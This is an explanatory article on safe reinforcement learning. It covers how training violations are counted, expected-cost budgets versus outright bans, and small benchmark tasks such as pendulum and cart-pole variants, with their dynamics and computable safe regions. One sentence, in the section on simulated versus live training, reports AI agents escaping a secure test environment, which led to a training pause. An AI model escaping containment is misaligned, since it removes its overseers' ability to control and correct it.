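# Small test environments for safe reinforcement learning and how training violations are reported

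## What is a training violation, and why count it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for what follows, and gradually changes its behaviour to raise the score. Researchers have trained programs this way to play Go and Atari games and to control robots. But some of the errors can do damage. A robot learning to walk falls over, and a car learning to drive may hit something. Safe reinforcement learning tries to keep the program out of states its designers have ruled out. Each time the program enters such a state during training is a training violation, and one measure of a method is how many violations occur.

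Many published counts come from very small simulated systems, such as a hinged pole or a cart with a pole on top. Two to four numbers can describe such a system at any moment.

### A pendulum that must not fall

Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, built a task called Upright from a standard simulated pendulum. A rigid pole turns about a hinge, and a motor can push it either way. The *state* is everything needed to describe the system at one moment. Here it consists of the pole's angle from the vertical and how fast that angle is changing, so the task has a state dimension of two. At each time step the learning program, called the *agent*, chooses an *action*, the torque to apply, and receives a *reward*. In Upright the reward is minus the square of the angle, so it is zero when the pole stands straight up and more negative the further the pole leans.

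A *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each state, and training consists of adjusting the policy. An *episode* is one attempt at the task. In Upright each episode starts with the pole 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) off the vertical and swinging back towards it, and lasts at most 200 steps. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{i}\,r(s_i,a_i)\Big],$$

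where $s_i$ and $a_i$ are the state and action at step $i$, $r$ is the reward, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Luo and Ma add a separate requirement that the pole must not drop below the horizontal. They set the limit at 1.5 radians from vertical on either side, slightly less than a right angle (about 1.57). States with angles within this limit make up the *safe set*. A time step spent outside the safe set is a *violating step*, and an episode with at least one such step is a *violating episode*. The two counts can differ greatly. If the pole spends the last 140 steps of an episode below the limit, that makes 140 violating steps but only one violating episode. In Upright, however, the episode ends as soon as the pole crosses the limit, so the two counts agree.

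A state can satisfy the limit even though every possible course of action from it ends in a violation. Luo and Ma call such a state *irrecoverable*. For example, the pole may be at 1.4 radians and falling too fast for the motor to stop it within the remaining tenth of a radian. A state is *viable* if some policy can avoid violations forever from there. The designers can write down the safe set in one line, but the agent has to discover or predict the border between viable and irrecoverable states, which depends on gravity, the speed of the pole and the strength of the motor.

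The experimenter also can't always step in. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, assume that nobody can stop an interaction with the system until the task ends, so the experimenter can't avoid a violation by halting one step before the limit.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei review several other definitions of safety. One counts an agent as safe if it can always get back to where it was. They object that this forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones. A list of prohibited states avoids that problem, but a violation count based on the list will miss any hazard its designers left out.

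### An average budget or an outright ban

The simplest way to tell an agent about a limit is to reduce its reward whenever it crosses the limit. Luo and Ma also do this, with a penalty of 30 points. They chose this value by trying different penalties with an ordinary learning algorithm and keeping the one that worked best. Ray and colleagues see two faults in relying on penalties alone. First, nobody can derive the right penalty from the safety requirement in advance. If the penalty is too small, unsafe behaviour remains worthwhile, and if it is too large, the agent may not learn anything. Second, a penalty that produces a safe policy by the end of training does not ensure that the earlier policies were safe.

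The usual remedy is to keep safety out of the reward and give it a measure of its own, the *cost*. The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost and a limit on it. In the version that Ray and colleagues use for their experiments, the agent must solve

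$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the episodes that policy π produces, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step. The cost is 1 at a violating step and 0 at any other, so the second sum is the number of violating steps in an episode. A person chooses the number $d$, called the *cost budget*. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a recent set of benchmark tasks, describes a bound on expected cumulative cost as the most widely adopted formulation in the field.

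The budget can be large. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe when its average cost per episode stays below 25. In some of their tasks the cost grows with the depth of an intrusion, but where each step's cost is 0 or 1, the rule allows an average of almost 25 violating steps per episode. An agent that stayed within that budget for 1,000 training episodes could take nearly 25,000 violating steps without breaking its constraint.

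The other kind of requirement is a ban. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big[c(s_t,a_t)\le \xi\big]=1\quad\text{for every step } t,$$

where ξ is the highest cost that any single step may incur. With a cost of 0 or 1 and ξ set to zero, this means no violating step at any time, with probability one. Wachi and colleagues note that the stricter demand usually lowers the reward an agent can reach, so there is a reason to prefer the budget where an occasional violation is tolerable.

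Average cost can hide how often a policy violates a limit. Suppose the pendulum's episode continues after a fall. One policy keeps the pole up in nine episodes out of ten, but in the tenth leaves it below the limit for 150 steps, so its expected cost is 15. A second policy lets the pole dip past the limit for one step in every episode, so its expected cost is 1. Both fit a budget of 25, and both break the ban. The second policy's expected cost is fifteen times lower, but it has a violation in every episode, while the first has one in only a tenth of its episodes.

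Some researchers therefore limit the probability that an episode contains any violation at all. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many robotics requirements take this form, such as a maximum chance of collision, and that it is not equivalent to a bound on expected cost. A bound on expected cost can still limit this probability. Wachi and colleagues use an elementary inequality to show that the probability of at least one violating step cannot exceed the expected number of violating steps. A budget of 0.01 expected violating steps per episode therefore guarantees that the probability of a violation is at most 1%, but a budget of 25 provides no such guarantee, because a probability is never greater than 1.

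For some hazards, it makes sense to limit a running total. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car, whose total energy use must stay below the charge in its battery until it reaches a charging station. No single step is dangerous, but the charge must last on every trip, because a driver can be stranded even if average use over many trips is acceptable. Wachi and colleagues show that a budget that must hold in every episode is equivalent to a step-by-step limit, once the agent tracks how much of the budget remains. For the car, no step may use more than the charge left. The common formulation is loose because it averages the total over episodes, and without that averaging a limit on the total can be as strict as a ban.

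### Safe at the end or safe throughout

A budget or a ban may apply only to the policy that training finally delivers, or to every policy the agent tries on the way. Wachi and colleagues marked whether each algorithm in their survey has a proven guarantee during training, after training has settled, or neither. Of the algorithms they list that learn by interaction under an expected-cost budget, only DOPE has a guarantee during training. Of the eight works they list on bans with a fixed limit, seven have one. Even DOPE guarantees only that the budget is met, so the agent can still take violating steps within it.

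Much of this comes from how the common methods work. A *Lagrangian* method trains the agent on the reward minus a weight times the cost. During training, the weight rises when the measured cost is above the budget and falls when it is below, so the agent has to exceed the budget before the pressure to be careful increases. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (2020), which uses a method of this family, states that the algorithm does not ensure safety while learning, only when it converges on a solution.

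Luo and Ma argue that a method that learns about danger only from costs it has already incurred must see unsafe episodes to learn what is safe, so it can never complete training without them. Their argument does not apply to methods that start with other knowledge, such as a prediction of how the system will move, which can show that a violation is coming before it occurs.

Mestres and colleagues agree that methods based on expected cost generally don't guarantee safety throughout learning, but they offer a partial guarantee. Under stated assumptions, and with high probability, their method keeps every policy within a margin of the constraint if the first policy was safe. The margin depends on the bias in the method's estimates, plus an error that shrinks as the agent collects more episodes between updates. In their theorem, "constraint violation" means the amount by which an expected value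 exceeds its limit. A training violation is a single event, such as a fall, and can occur even when that amount is zero.

Yang and colleagues use the term *safe exploration* only for the stricter standard, which requires every intermediate policy to be safe as well as the final one. An agent can fail this standard and still end with a safe policy. If it drops the pole in each of its first 300 episodes and never again, its final policy is safe, but 300 of its training episodes contain violations. Ray and colleagues therefore score the final policy separately from safety during training, and they want the training score to cover everything the agent did rather than a separate set of test episodes.

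### Simulated training and live training

Whether those 300 falls matter depends on where they happened. Yang and colleagues distinguish two modes. In *offline training and online implementation*, the agent learns in an accurate simulator or from a large body of existing data, and only the finished policy runs on the real system. Yang and colleagues see no need for safe exploration in this mode, because the agent can fail any number of times during training. In *simultaneous online training and implementation*, the agent learns while operating the real system, so a violation can be a broken robot or a collision with a pedestrian. Training in a simulator first reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because an agent that keeps learning on the real system will still meet conditions outside the region known to be safe.

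It is uncertain how much training will take place in the real world. In 2019, Ray and colleagues acknowledged that simulators had made most of the field's successes possible. They expected this to change because some problems would be too hard to simulate well, especially those involving very complex surroundings or interaction between people and AI systems. Developers would then train directly in the real world.

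Simulation has worked better for robot movement than that forecast might suggest. Mestres and colleagues trained control policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone in simulation, then ran them on the physical machines with no further training. The drone's task was to fly between waypoints without collisions, and Ray and colleagues argued mainly from human behaviour and complexity, so the result does not refute them. Yang and colleagues, also writing in 2026, still hold that perfect simulators are rarely available for robotics and autonomous driving. Unsafe events during development now concern the makers of large AI models too. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported a halt after AI agents escaped a secure test environment, a kind of event that the small benchmarks do not measure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, begins its list of protections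 with the containment of models during research.

The pendulum and the cart with a pole are simulations, so violations in them hurt nobody. Researchers count them as a substitute for measuring how often the same learning process would drive a real machine past its limits, which would be expensive. A developer who plans to train in a simulator and install the result can reasonably ignore the count and consider only the final policy. A developer who plans to train on the machine itself can use the count to estimate how many violations to expect, but the estimate is only as good as the simulation's resemblance to the real machine.

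## Which small environments are used, and why?

Most small test environments in safe reinforcement learning are standard control engineering problems with a safety limit added. Many come from OpenAI Gym, a 2016 library of simulated tasks such as balancing a pole or driving up a hill. Researchers forbid some of the simulation's states and often rewrite the reward, so two tasks built on the same pendulum can differ considerably in difficulty.

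### Four tasks with a pole

Luo and Ma built four tasks. In three of them, the agent earns the most reward by going close to where it could fail. In the fourth, Upright, an agent that improves its score also moves further from failure.

*Tilt* has the same pendulum, limit and 200-step episodes as Upright. Only the reward changes, to

$$r=-(\theta_{\text{limit}}-\theta)^2,\qquad \theta_{\text{limit}}\approx-0.4115,$$

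where θ is the pole's angle from vertical in radians. The agent now scores best with the pole leaning about 24 degrees to one side. Luo and Ma chose this angle because it is the furthest from vertical at which the motor can hold the pole still. Gravity turns a leaning pole with a force proportional to the sine of its angle, and the sine of 0.4115 is 0.4. The motor can therefore hold at most 40% of the turning force that gravity exerts on a horizontal pole. If the pole comes to rest slightly beyond 0.4115 radians, even full torque can't stop it from falling past the limit. The best position in Tilt is thus more than a radian inside the safe set, but it lies on the border between viable and irrecoverable states. An agent that approaches it a little too fast will overshoot and drop the pole.

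In *Move* and *Swing*, the agent moves a cart along a short track, and a pole hinged on top moves in response. The state consists of the cart's position x, the pole's angle θ, and the speed of each. In both tasks, the track ends at 1, but x must stay within 0.9 of the centre. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps.

In Move, the pole must also stay within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of vertical, and the reward is x². The cart starts in the centre, where the reward is zero, so an agent that only balances the pole there is safe but earns nothing. Holding the cart at 0.8 for a full episode would earn 640 points, and holding it at 0.9 would earn 810, about a quarter more. To get that extra reward, the agent has to cover the last stretch before the limit slowly enough not to tip the pole.

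In Swing the angle limit is 1.5 radians and the reward is θ². A lean of 0.1 radians earns 0.01 points per step, and a lean of 1.4 earns nearly 2. The pole can't rest at such an angle, so the best policy swings it back and forth. After each swing the cart has to drive under the pole to raise it again before the track runs out.

All four tasks use Upright's 30-point penalty and end the episode early after a violation, but the effect of ending early depends on the task's rewards. In Move and Swing the rewards are never negative, so an agent that fails also loses any reward it would have earned later. In Upright and Tilt the rewards are never positive, so ending early spares the agent further losses, and only the penalty discourages it from falling to avoid them.

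### Grids, lanes and hills

Yang and colleagues test their method on three systems whose states they restrict to the points of a grid. They measure how much of the grid the method can prove safe, so the tasks need no reward and have no fixed episode length. The simplest is the *double integrator*, an object that moves along a line:

$$p_{t+1}=p_t+v_t,\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t+u_t .$$

The position p, velocity v and action u are integers, with p from −20 to 20, v from −15 to 15 and u from −2 to 2. The grid has 1,271 states, and leaving it is a violation.

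Yang and colleagues' pendulum has 21 possible angles, up to 0.5 radians either side of zero, and 21 possible speeds, which makes 441 states, each with seven possible torques. It is coarser than the pendulum in Upright, and gravity also acts on it differently. In their printed equation, gravity pulls the pole back towards angle zero, which makes zero the hanging position, whereas in Upright the pole falls away from zero.

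The third system is a *unicycle*, which in control engineering means an idealised vehicle that moves in the direction it faces. Two coordinates give its position and a third variable gives its heading. It travels at a constant 1 metre per second and the agent can only steer, so it has to turn early enough to avoid a rectangular obstacle.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) also uses a unicycle, but this one can change speed and drives along a straight lane. The state consists of its distance from the centre of the lane, its speed and its heading. The state leaves out the distance travelled along the lane because it doesn't affect safety or reward. The unicycle must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre and keep its heading within 60 degrees of the lane's direction.

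Its reward, however, is for following a winding path that swings 2.5 metres to each side. An agent that followed the path perfectly would be outside the permitted lane, and so in violation, for nearly half of the 20-second episode. The reward is minus a weighted sum of squared errors, after scaling, with a weight of 50 on sideways position, 20 on speed and 10 on heading. Accelerating and steering also carry very small penalties. Yun and colleagues chose the weights for path-following alone, so that safety had to come from the method they were testing.

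In *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026) add limits to three small Gym tasks but keep the tasks' aims. In the pendulum task, an agent normally learns to swing the pole through a full turn to gain momentum. They start the pole above the horizontal, where it may not need a full swing, and forbid angles of −0.8 radians or below. In *MountainCar*, a car has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. The track extends to −1.2 on the left, but the car must stay to the right of −1.0. This limits the momentum it can build up, so the rule conflicts with the aim much as the limits in Move and Swing do. In the third task, a cart with a pole must stay within 0.3 of the centre.

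*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) uses *Circle2D*, a task that makes the conflict between reward and safety easy to see. The agent moves in a plane and earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a circle, but the circle is off limits, and each step inside it incurs a cost of 1. The task has four levels. At level 0 the circle is solid, so an agent that tries to enter stays where it was and incurs a cost of 1. At level 1 the agent can enter. Levels 2 and 3 add extra notches to the circle, so an agent can settle in a shallow notch and miss the deepest one.

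| Task | Source | State variables | Safe set | Reward | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | Luo and Ma | Pole angle θ, angular speed | θ within ±1.5 rad | −θ² | 200 steps |
| Tilt | Luo and Ma | Same as Upright | θ within ±1.5 rad | −(θ + 0.4115)² | 200 steps |
| Move | Luo and Ma | Cart position x, pole angle θ, both speeds | x within ±0.9, θ within ±0.2 rad | x² | 1,000 steps |
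| Swing | Luo and Ma | Same as Move | x within ±0.9, θ within ±1.5 rad | θ² | 1,000 steps |
| Double integrator | Yang and colleagues | Position, velocity | Position within ±20, velocity within ±15 | None | Not fixed |
| Gridded pendulum | Yang and colleagues | Pole angle, angular speed | Angle within ±0.5 rad, speed within ±2 rad/s | None | Not fixed |
| Unicycle with obstacle | Yang and colleagues | Two position coordinates, heading | Outside a rectangle | None | Not fixed |
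| Lane-keeping | Yun and colleagues | Sideways position, speed, heading | Position within ±1.8 m, heading within ±60° | Minus weighted squared error from a winding path | 400 steps |
| SafetyPendulum | Majumdar and colleagues | Pole angle, angular speed | Angle above −0.8 rad | For balancing upright | 200 steps |
| SafetyMountainCar | Majumdar and colleagues | Car position, speed | Position above −1.0 | For reaching the hilltop | Up to 1,000 steps |
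| SafetyInvertedPendulum | Majumdar and colleagues | Cart position, pole angle, both speeds | Cart within ±0.3 | For keeping the pole up | Up to 1,000 steps |
| Circle2D | Eckel and colleagues | Position in a plane | Outside a circular region | Higher nearer the circle's centre | Up to 50 steps |

### State dimension and observation size

Papers do not always measure the size of a task the same way. Majumdar and colleagues list Gym's pendulum with a state dimension of 3, while Luo and Ma list it with 2. The physical system has two state variables in both cases, but what the agent observes differs.

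Gym's standard pendulum gives the agent the cosine and sine of the pole's angle, and its angular speed. A full turn returns the pole to the same position, but a plain angle either keeps growing or jumps from one end of its range to the other. Using the cosine and sine avoids the jump. Together they carry no more information than the angle, because their squares always sum to one. Luo and Ma give their agent the angle and angular speed directly.

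The drone that Yun and colleagues use as a larger test also has a redundant number in its state. They describe it as 10-dimensional. Three numbers give its position, three its velocity and four its orientation. The four orientation numbers form a unit quaternion, so their squares sum to one, and nine independent numbers would be enough.

Camera images can contain a lot of data even when the scene is simple. In CRAX, a benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, an agent can learn from colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each image contains 12,288 numbers, even if it shows only one simple robot among a few hazards. An image can also contain too little information, since a single still frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

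The state dimension determines how many points a complete grid of the system needs, while the observation size determines how many inputs the agent's neural network has. If a paper doesn't list the variables, its "state dimension" may be an observation size. For example, Majumdar and colleagues give a state dimension of 376 for a simulated humanoid, but 376 is the length of Gym's observation.

### Earlier tasks

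Some earlier methods required small systems. Yang and colleagues cite as representative a 2017 method by Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues, who tested it on a simulated inverted pendulum. The method predicts the system's motion with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a margin of error to every prediction. Berkenkamp and colleagues used these predictions to compute a region that the system should not leave, collected data inside it, and enlarged it as the margins shrank. Luo and Ma point out that this method and a related 2018 method by Spencer Richards and colleagues have to divide the state space into small cells, so they work only in low dimensions. Luo and Ma's own method doesn't need the cells, but they kept to small systems for another reason.

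Other small tasks do not simulate physics. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a set of small boards on which an agent moves from square to square. Tomilin and colleagues describe it as typical of a period when researchers studied safe reinforcement learning mostly in simple two-dimensional settings.

Later projects returned to continuous movement. *Recovery RL*, from 2021, included navigation tasks in a plane. Its agent learns from existing data when to switch from the policy that pursues the task to a second policy that retreats from danger. In 2022, *safe-control-gym* put the cart with a pole and simplified drones into a physics simulator for comparing control methods. Much larger suites were available by then, so researchers who use small tasks in 2026 do so by choice.

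### Do the reasons for small systems hold up?

Luo and Ma explain why they use systems with only two to four state variables. Their method first learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state, and then uses it to decide which actions are safe. If such a method fails on a large robot, the cause could be a poor model or poor use of a good one. A small system is easier to model, so a failure there is more likely to come from how the method decides which actions are safe.

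The separation is only partial. For Move and Swing, Luo and Ma trained the first model on 500 safe episodes before the main learning began. In Swing they also collected six episodes per round of training instead of one, because the task needed a better model. Even in the double integrator, whose motion can be written as two lines of addition, the outcome can depend heavily on an assumption about the dynamics. The method of Yang and colleagues assumes a bound on how sharply the next state can change when the current state and action change. It found everything that was safe with the bound at 1.9, but only about 1% of it at 2.0, a more cautious value.

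Giving the method the true dynamics separates the two problems more cleanly. Yun and colleagues do this, so a failure in their experiments can't be due to a poor model, and they can run the same kind of test on the drone. This option suits researchers who want to study safety alone, but not Luo and Ma, who ask whether an agent can learn the dynamics and stay safe at the same time. A small system is a reasonable compromise for them, though it simplifies the step they identify as the main obstacle to larger systems.

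Small systems have another advantage that is harder to replace: a researcher can compute the right answer and compare the method with it. Yang and colleagues do this for pairs of a state x and an action u. They give each pair a number G and update all the numbers repeatedly by the rule

$$G_{k+1}(x,u)=c(x)+\big(1-c(x)\big)\,\gamma\,\min_{u'}G_k(x',u').$$

Here c(x) is 1 if the state x breaks a limit and 0 if it doesn't, x′ is the next state, u′ is any action available there, and γ is a number below 1. A state-action pair whose state already breaks a limit gets the value 1. A pair that leads to an unavoidable violation one step later gets γ, two steps later γ², and so on. If the agent can avoid violations forever, the value settles at 0, so the pairs with value 0 are exactly the safe ones.

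This comparison can show that a method has missed safe pairs, which a violation count cannot. On the gridded pendulum, the method of Yang and colleagues had no violations, but with the default settings it found only 52% of the safe pairs. However, the computed answer is exact only for the gridded pendulum, in which the angle and speed move between fixed values instead of changing smoothly.

A dense check is still practical with three variables. Yun and colleagues tested their recovery policy for the lane-keeping vehicle from almost 4.9 million starting points, simulating whether the vehicle could return within a second, without a violation, to a small region already proved safe. For the drone, they considered a uniform grid intractable and instead sampled 3,584 starting points, mostly near its intended path. Such a sample can show roughly how often recovery works near the path, but it can't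 establish the full set of safe states.

A third reason to use small environments is that the safe region can be drawn in full when the state has only two variables. For a pendulum, a plot of angle against speed can show every state that the method classifies as safe. With more variables, the researcher has to leave something out. Luo and Ma plot the safe region for Move by position and angle, omitting both speeds. They warn that some states on the agent's path appear to lie outside the region only because of this omission.

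A cross-section can also make a result look better than it is, even when the system has only three variables. Yang and colleagues plot their unicycle's safe region with the heading fixed straight ahead, and in that plot the method appears to have found the whole region. But across all headings and actions, it had found 95.78% of the safe state-action pairs.

The last common argument is that small tasks are quick to repeat. Eckel and colleagues designed Circle2D for quick evaluation and trained on it for 1 million steps, compared with 10 million on the larger tasks in the same study. Majumdar and colleagues trained their method on the pendulum in 14 minutes and on a humanoid in about eight and a half hours. Most of that difference comes from the number of training steps, 50,000 against 1 million, since each step took less than twice as long on the humanoid.

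Computing time also depends heavily on the method. Proving things about a pendulum at every round of training takes a lot of computation, even though simulating one takes little. Luo and Ma report about 12 hours on one graphics processor (GPU) for a single run of Upright, Tilt or Move, and about 60 hours for Swing. In a typical Swing run, 33 of those hours went into learning the function that marks out the safe region. Four runs of all four tasks would take 16 days on one GPU.

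Researchers also don't always use the computation saved by small environments to do more runs. Eckel and colleagues averaged over three runs on Circle2D, which is hard to justify for a task built to be fast. Luo and Ma ran each algorithm four times, but the computation needed for each run is a fair explanation.

### The case for larger suites

Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in 2019 so that researchers could measure progress on a shared set of high-dimensional tasks, in which simulated robots move among hazards. Safety-Gymnasium, which Jiaming Ji and colleagues published in 2023, added more robots, tasks and algorithms. Tomilin and colleagues built CRAX partly on the same tasks. It includes a humanoid that must walk under a low ceiling and a spider-like robot that must walk with some of its legs off the ground. Each kind of task has three levels of difficulty, so that current methods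 can learn something at the lowest level and still have room to improve at the highest.

The variety of tasks in a suite such as CRAX is a good reason to prefer it. In CRAX, an algorithm called FOCOPS did well on navigation tasks and badly on several walking tasks. Luo and Ma's four tasks all involve keeping control of a pole, so testing on them could not reveal such a difference.

Small tasks can also make it hard to tell methods apart. Majumdar and colleagues found that their method performed about as well as the baselines on the pendulum and MountainCar, and did better mainly on larger robots. They attributed this to the short training on the small tasks. On Luo and Ma's tasks, however, the methods differed sharply in their numbers of violations. Even a task with two state variables can separate methods when its best policies run close to the limit.

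Fast simulators have also made computing time a weaker reason to use small environments. CRAX runs thousands of copies of a task at once on a GPU and reaches about a million steps per second on its simpler tasks. At that speed, the 500 million steps of one training run take a little over eight minutes to simulate. CRAX uses much newer hardware than Luo and Ma did, and its methods do far less computation per step than theirs. Even so, researchers no longer have to choose a task as simple as a pendulum just to get many quick runs.

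Tomilin and colleagues used this speed to measure how many runs a comparison needs. They computed a 95% confidence interval for each method's final score. Its half-width was about 90% of the average score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, and further runs narrowed it little. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three runs than with twenty, because the first three happened to have similar scores. These numbers come from larger tasks and may not apply to a pendulum, but they are a reason to be careful with averages over three or four runs.

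The larger suites lack the stricter test of whether a method can train without a single violation. Tomilin and colleagues evaluate safety only through a budget on average cost, and they leave out methods that learn a dynamics model. To run the stricter test on such a method, a researcher would have to define new limits in CRAX and supply the baselines. Luo and Ma designed their small tasks for this test.

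## How can a task with two state variables be hard to learn safely?

Upright and Tilt have only two state variables, an angle and a speed, but most states within their limit are irrecoverable, and a pole in one of them can stay within the limit for many more steps. An agent that learns about danger only when the pole falls can therefore learn about it many steps after the fall became unavoidable.

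### Where the pole becomes irrecoverable

The viable states of Gym's pendulum can be worked out by hand. The Farama Foundation's *Pendulum*, the task's official documentation, gives gravity as 10 and the torque u as between −2 and 2. It lists no change in behaviour since the first version, which Luo and Ma used. Moens, in *Pendulum*, a tutorial that rebuilds the task for another software library, prints the equation of motion and sets the pole's mass and length to 1. With these constants, the angular acceleration is

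$$\ddot\theta = 15\sin\theta + 3u .$$

The first term is gravity, which pulls a leaning pole further over, and the second is the motor. At full torque the motor contributes 6, so it can hold the pole still only where 15 sin θ is at most 6. The largest such angle is 0.4115 radians, which is Tilt's target angle, so Luo and Ma evidently kept the standard ratio of motor strength to gravity. A pole at rest between that angle and the 1.5-radian limit will fall past the limit whatever the motor does.

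A moving pole can be irrecoverable even when it is exactly upright. Suppose it passes the vertical at speed ω and the motor pushes back with full torque. The pole slows down until it reaches 0.4115 radians, but beyond that angle gravity is stronger than the motor and speeds it up again. It must therefore stop before 0.4115 radians. The fastest pole that can do so has just enough energy to get there:

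$$\tfrac12\omega^2 = 6(0.4115) - 15\,(1-\cos 0.4115)\approx 1.217,\qquad \omega\approx 1.56\ \text{rad/s}.$$

A pole that passes upright faster than about 89 degrees per second will fall whatever the motor does. At 17 degrees from upright (0.3 radians), it can recover only if it is moving outward at no more than about 24 degrees per second (0.42 radians per second).

These speeds are approximate because the calculation treats time as continuous, while the simulator updates the speed and then the angle every 0.05 seconds. Calculated step by step with the simulator's equations, the highest recoverable speed at the vertical is closer to 1.7 radians per second.

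The same energy balance gives the viable speeds at every other angle. The simulator caps the speed at 8 radians per second in either direction, and only about a fifth of the combinations of angle and speed within that cap and the 1.5-radian limit are viable. The fraction depends on the cap, since most of the fastest states are irrecoverable.

A pole that can no longer be saved can also take many steps to fall. If it starts at rest at 0.5 radians, with the motor pushing back at full torque, it moves less than 0.05 radians in the first five simulator steps. It crosses the limit on the 18th step, 0.9 seconds after the start. The agent observes a cost of zero on each of the first 17 steps, even though no action could have saved the pole.

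### Why learning from costs requires a violation

As Luo and Ma argue, a method that learns about danger only from costs can't reach zero violations. Until the first violation, every cost the agent has observed is zero. Two systems can therefore give the agent identical data even though an action it has never tried in its current state is safe in the first and leads to a fall in the second. With the same data, the agent must choose in the same way in both. If it tries the action, it has a violation in the second system, and if it never does, it never learns whether the action was safe.

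A neural network trained to predict costs has the same problem, because if every cost in the training data is zero, it can fit the data perfectly by predicting zero everywhere.

An agent can avoid all violations by starting with a safe policy and never trying anything else, but then it learns nothing about how to earn more reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar dilemma about reward, the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell in advance which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee high reward without further assumptions.

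The argument shows that at least one violation is necessary, but not how many. On the pendulum, the existing methods that Luo and Ma tested each had at least 80 violating episodes. The delay before a fall is plausibly part of the reason. The agent receives the violation signal when the pole passes 1.5 radians, and then has to work out which of many earlier states was the last recoverable one.

Telling the agent where the limit is doesn't solve this either, because it still wouldn't know that it must stop by 0.4115 radians. Existing data that includes falls can teach it some of this, but those falls are violations that happened before training instead of during it.

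### What can replace the missing violations

Plaut and colleagues group earlier work by the assumption it makes to avoid the dilemma. Many methods assume that the agent can recover from any error, for example because each episode starts afresh. That assumption holds for a simulated pendulum but not for a robot that breaks when it falls. Other methods give the agent prior knowledge, such as the exact safety constraint or a policy already known to be safe.

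Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor, who shows what to do in the current state. They also assume that the agent can apply what it learns to similar states, though less reliably as the similarity decreases. They prove that, under these assumptions, the agent's average shortfall in reward relative to the mentor goes to zero over time. The agent also asks for help less and less often.

The guaranteed improvement is slow, even with few state variables. The bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows with T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where n is the number of dimensions. Halving the bound on the average shortfall takes 64 times as many steps with two dimensions and 1,024 times as many with four.

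The assumption about similar states also doesn't help when every new state is far from every known one. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) proves this for an agent that can act or abstain at each step. Abstaining always earns zero. Acting earns at most 1 but can do unlimited damage, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. The agent knows that acting is good in one state.

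Suppose every situation the agent meets over T steps lies at distance T from the familiar one. The reward for acting could be 1 in all of them or as low as 1 − LT. If the agent acts even once, it risks losing about LT. If it never acts, it may give up a total reward of T. Either way, the possible loss grows in proportion to T, so no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss per step goes to zero. For caution to work, some unfamiliar situations must be close to familiar ones.

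For a pendulum, the agent can get this kind of knowledge from a dynamics model and an assumption of *Lipschitz continuity*. The assumption says that similar states and actions lead to similar next states:

$$\|f(x_1,u_1)-f(x_2,u_2)\|\le L\,\|(x_1,u_1)-(x_2,u_2)\| .$$

Here f gives the true next state, and the Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which a difference between two starting points can grow in one step.

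*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) combines a calibrated dynamics model and known Lipschitz constants with a policy that is safe from the start. During each episode, the method adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of what the safe policy would incur from then on. If a new action would bring the total up to the cost budget, the safe policy takes over. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, every training episode satisfies the constraint with high probability. But the constraint limits expected cost, so the proof rules out every violating step only if the budget is zero.

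### How a safe region grows

Yang and colleagues study the stricter case, in which no violation is acceptable. Their method, *safe equilibrium exploration*, starts from a dynamics model that gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. They assume the model is calibrated, so the true next state is always in the set.

The method first finds every state-action pair that can be proved safe using the model. It applies the update rule that gives the true answer for a known system, but uses the worst next state in the model's set instead of the true one. The resulting pairs make up the *feasible zone*. Their states all satisfy the limits, and every possible next state also has an action in the zone, so the agent always has another safe action.

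The agent then explores the whole zone. Yang and colleagues assume that it can start from any state, so it can try every state-action pair in the zone. For each pair, it replaces the set of possible next states with the one it observed.

These observations also narrow the sets outside the zone. The method discards any predicted next state that is too far from everything that could follow a nearby pair, because that transition would break the Lipschitz condition. With smaller sets, the method can prove more pairs safe, and the zone grows. The two steps repeat until neither the zone nor the model changes, a point Yang and colleagues call the equilibrium.

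They also prove that the feasible zone can grow only if a model update rules out a next state that was previously possible from some pair outside the zone. Let Z be the largest feasible zone under the old model, and suppose the updated model allows a larger one. Under the updated model, every possible next state from each added pair must lie inside the larger zone. If that had already been true under the old model, the larger zone would have been feasible then too, and Z would not have been the largest. Because the agent can only collect data inside Z, the zone can grow only if the agent can use that data to learn something about the system outside Z.

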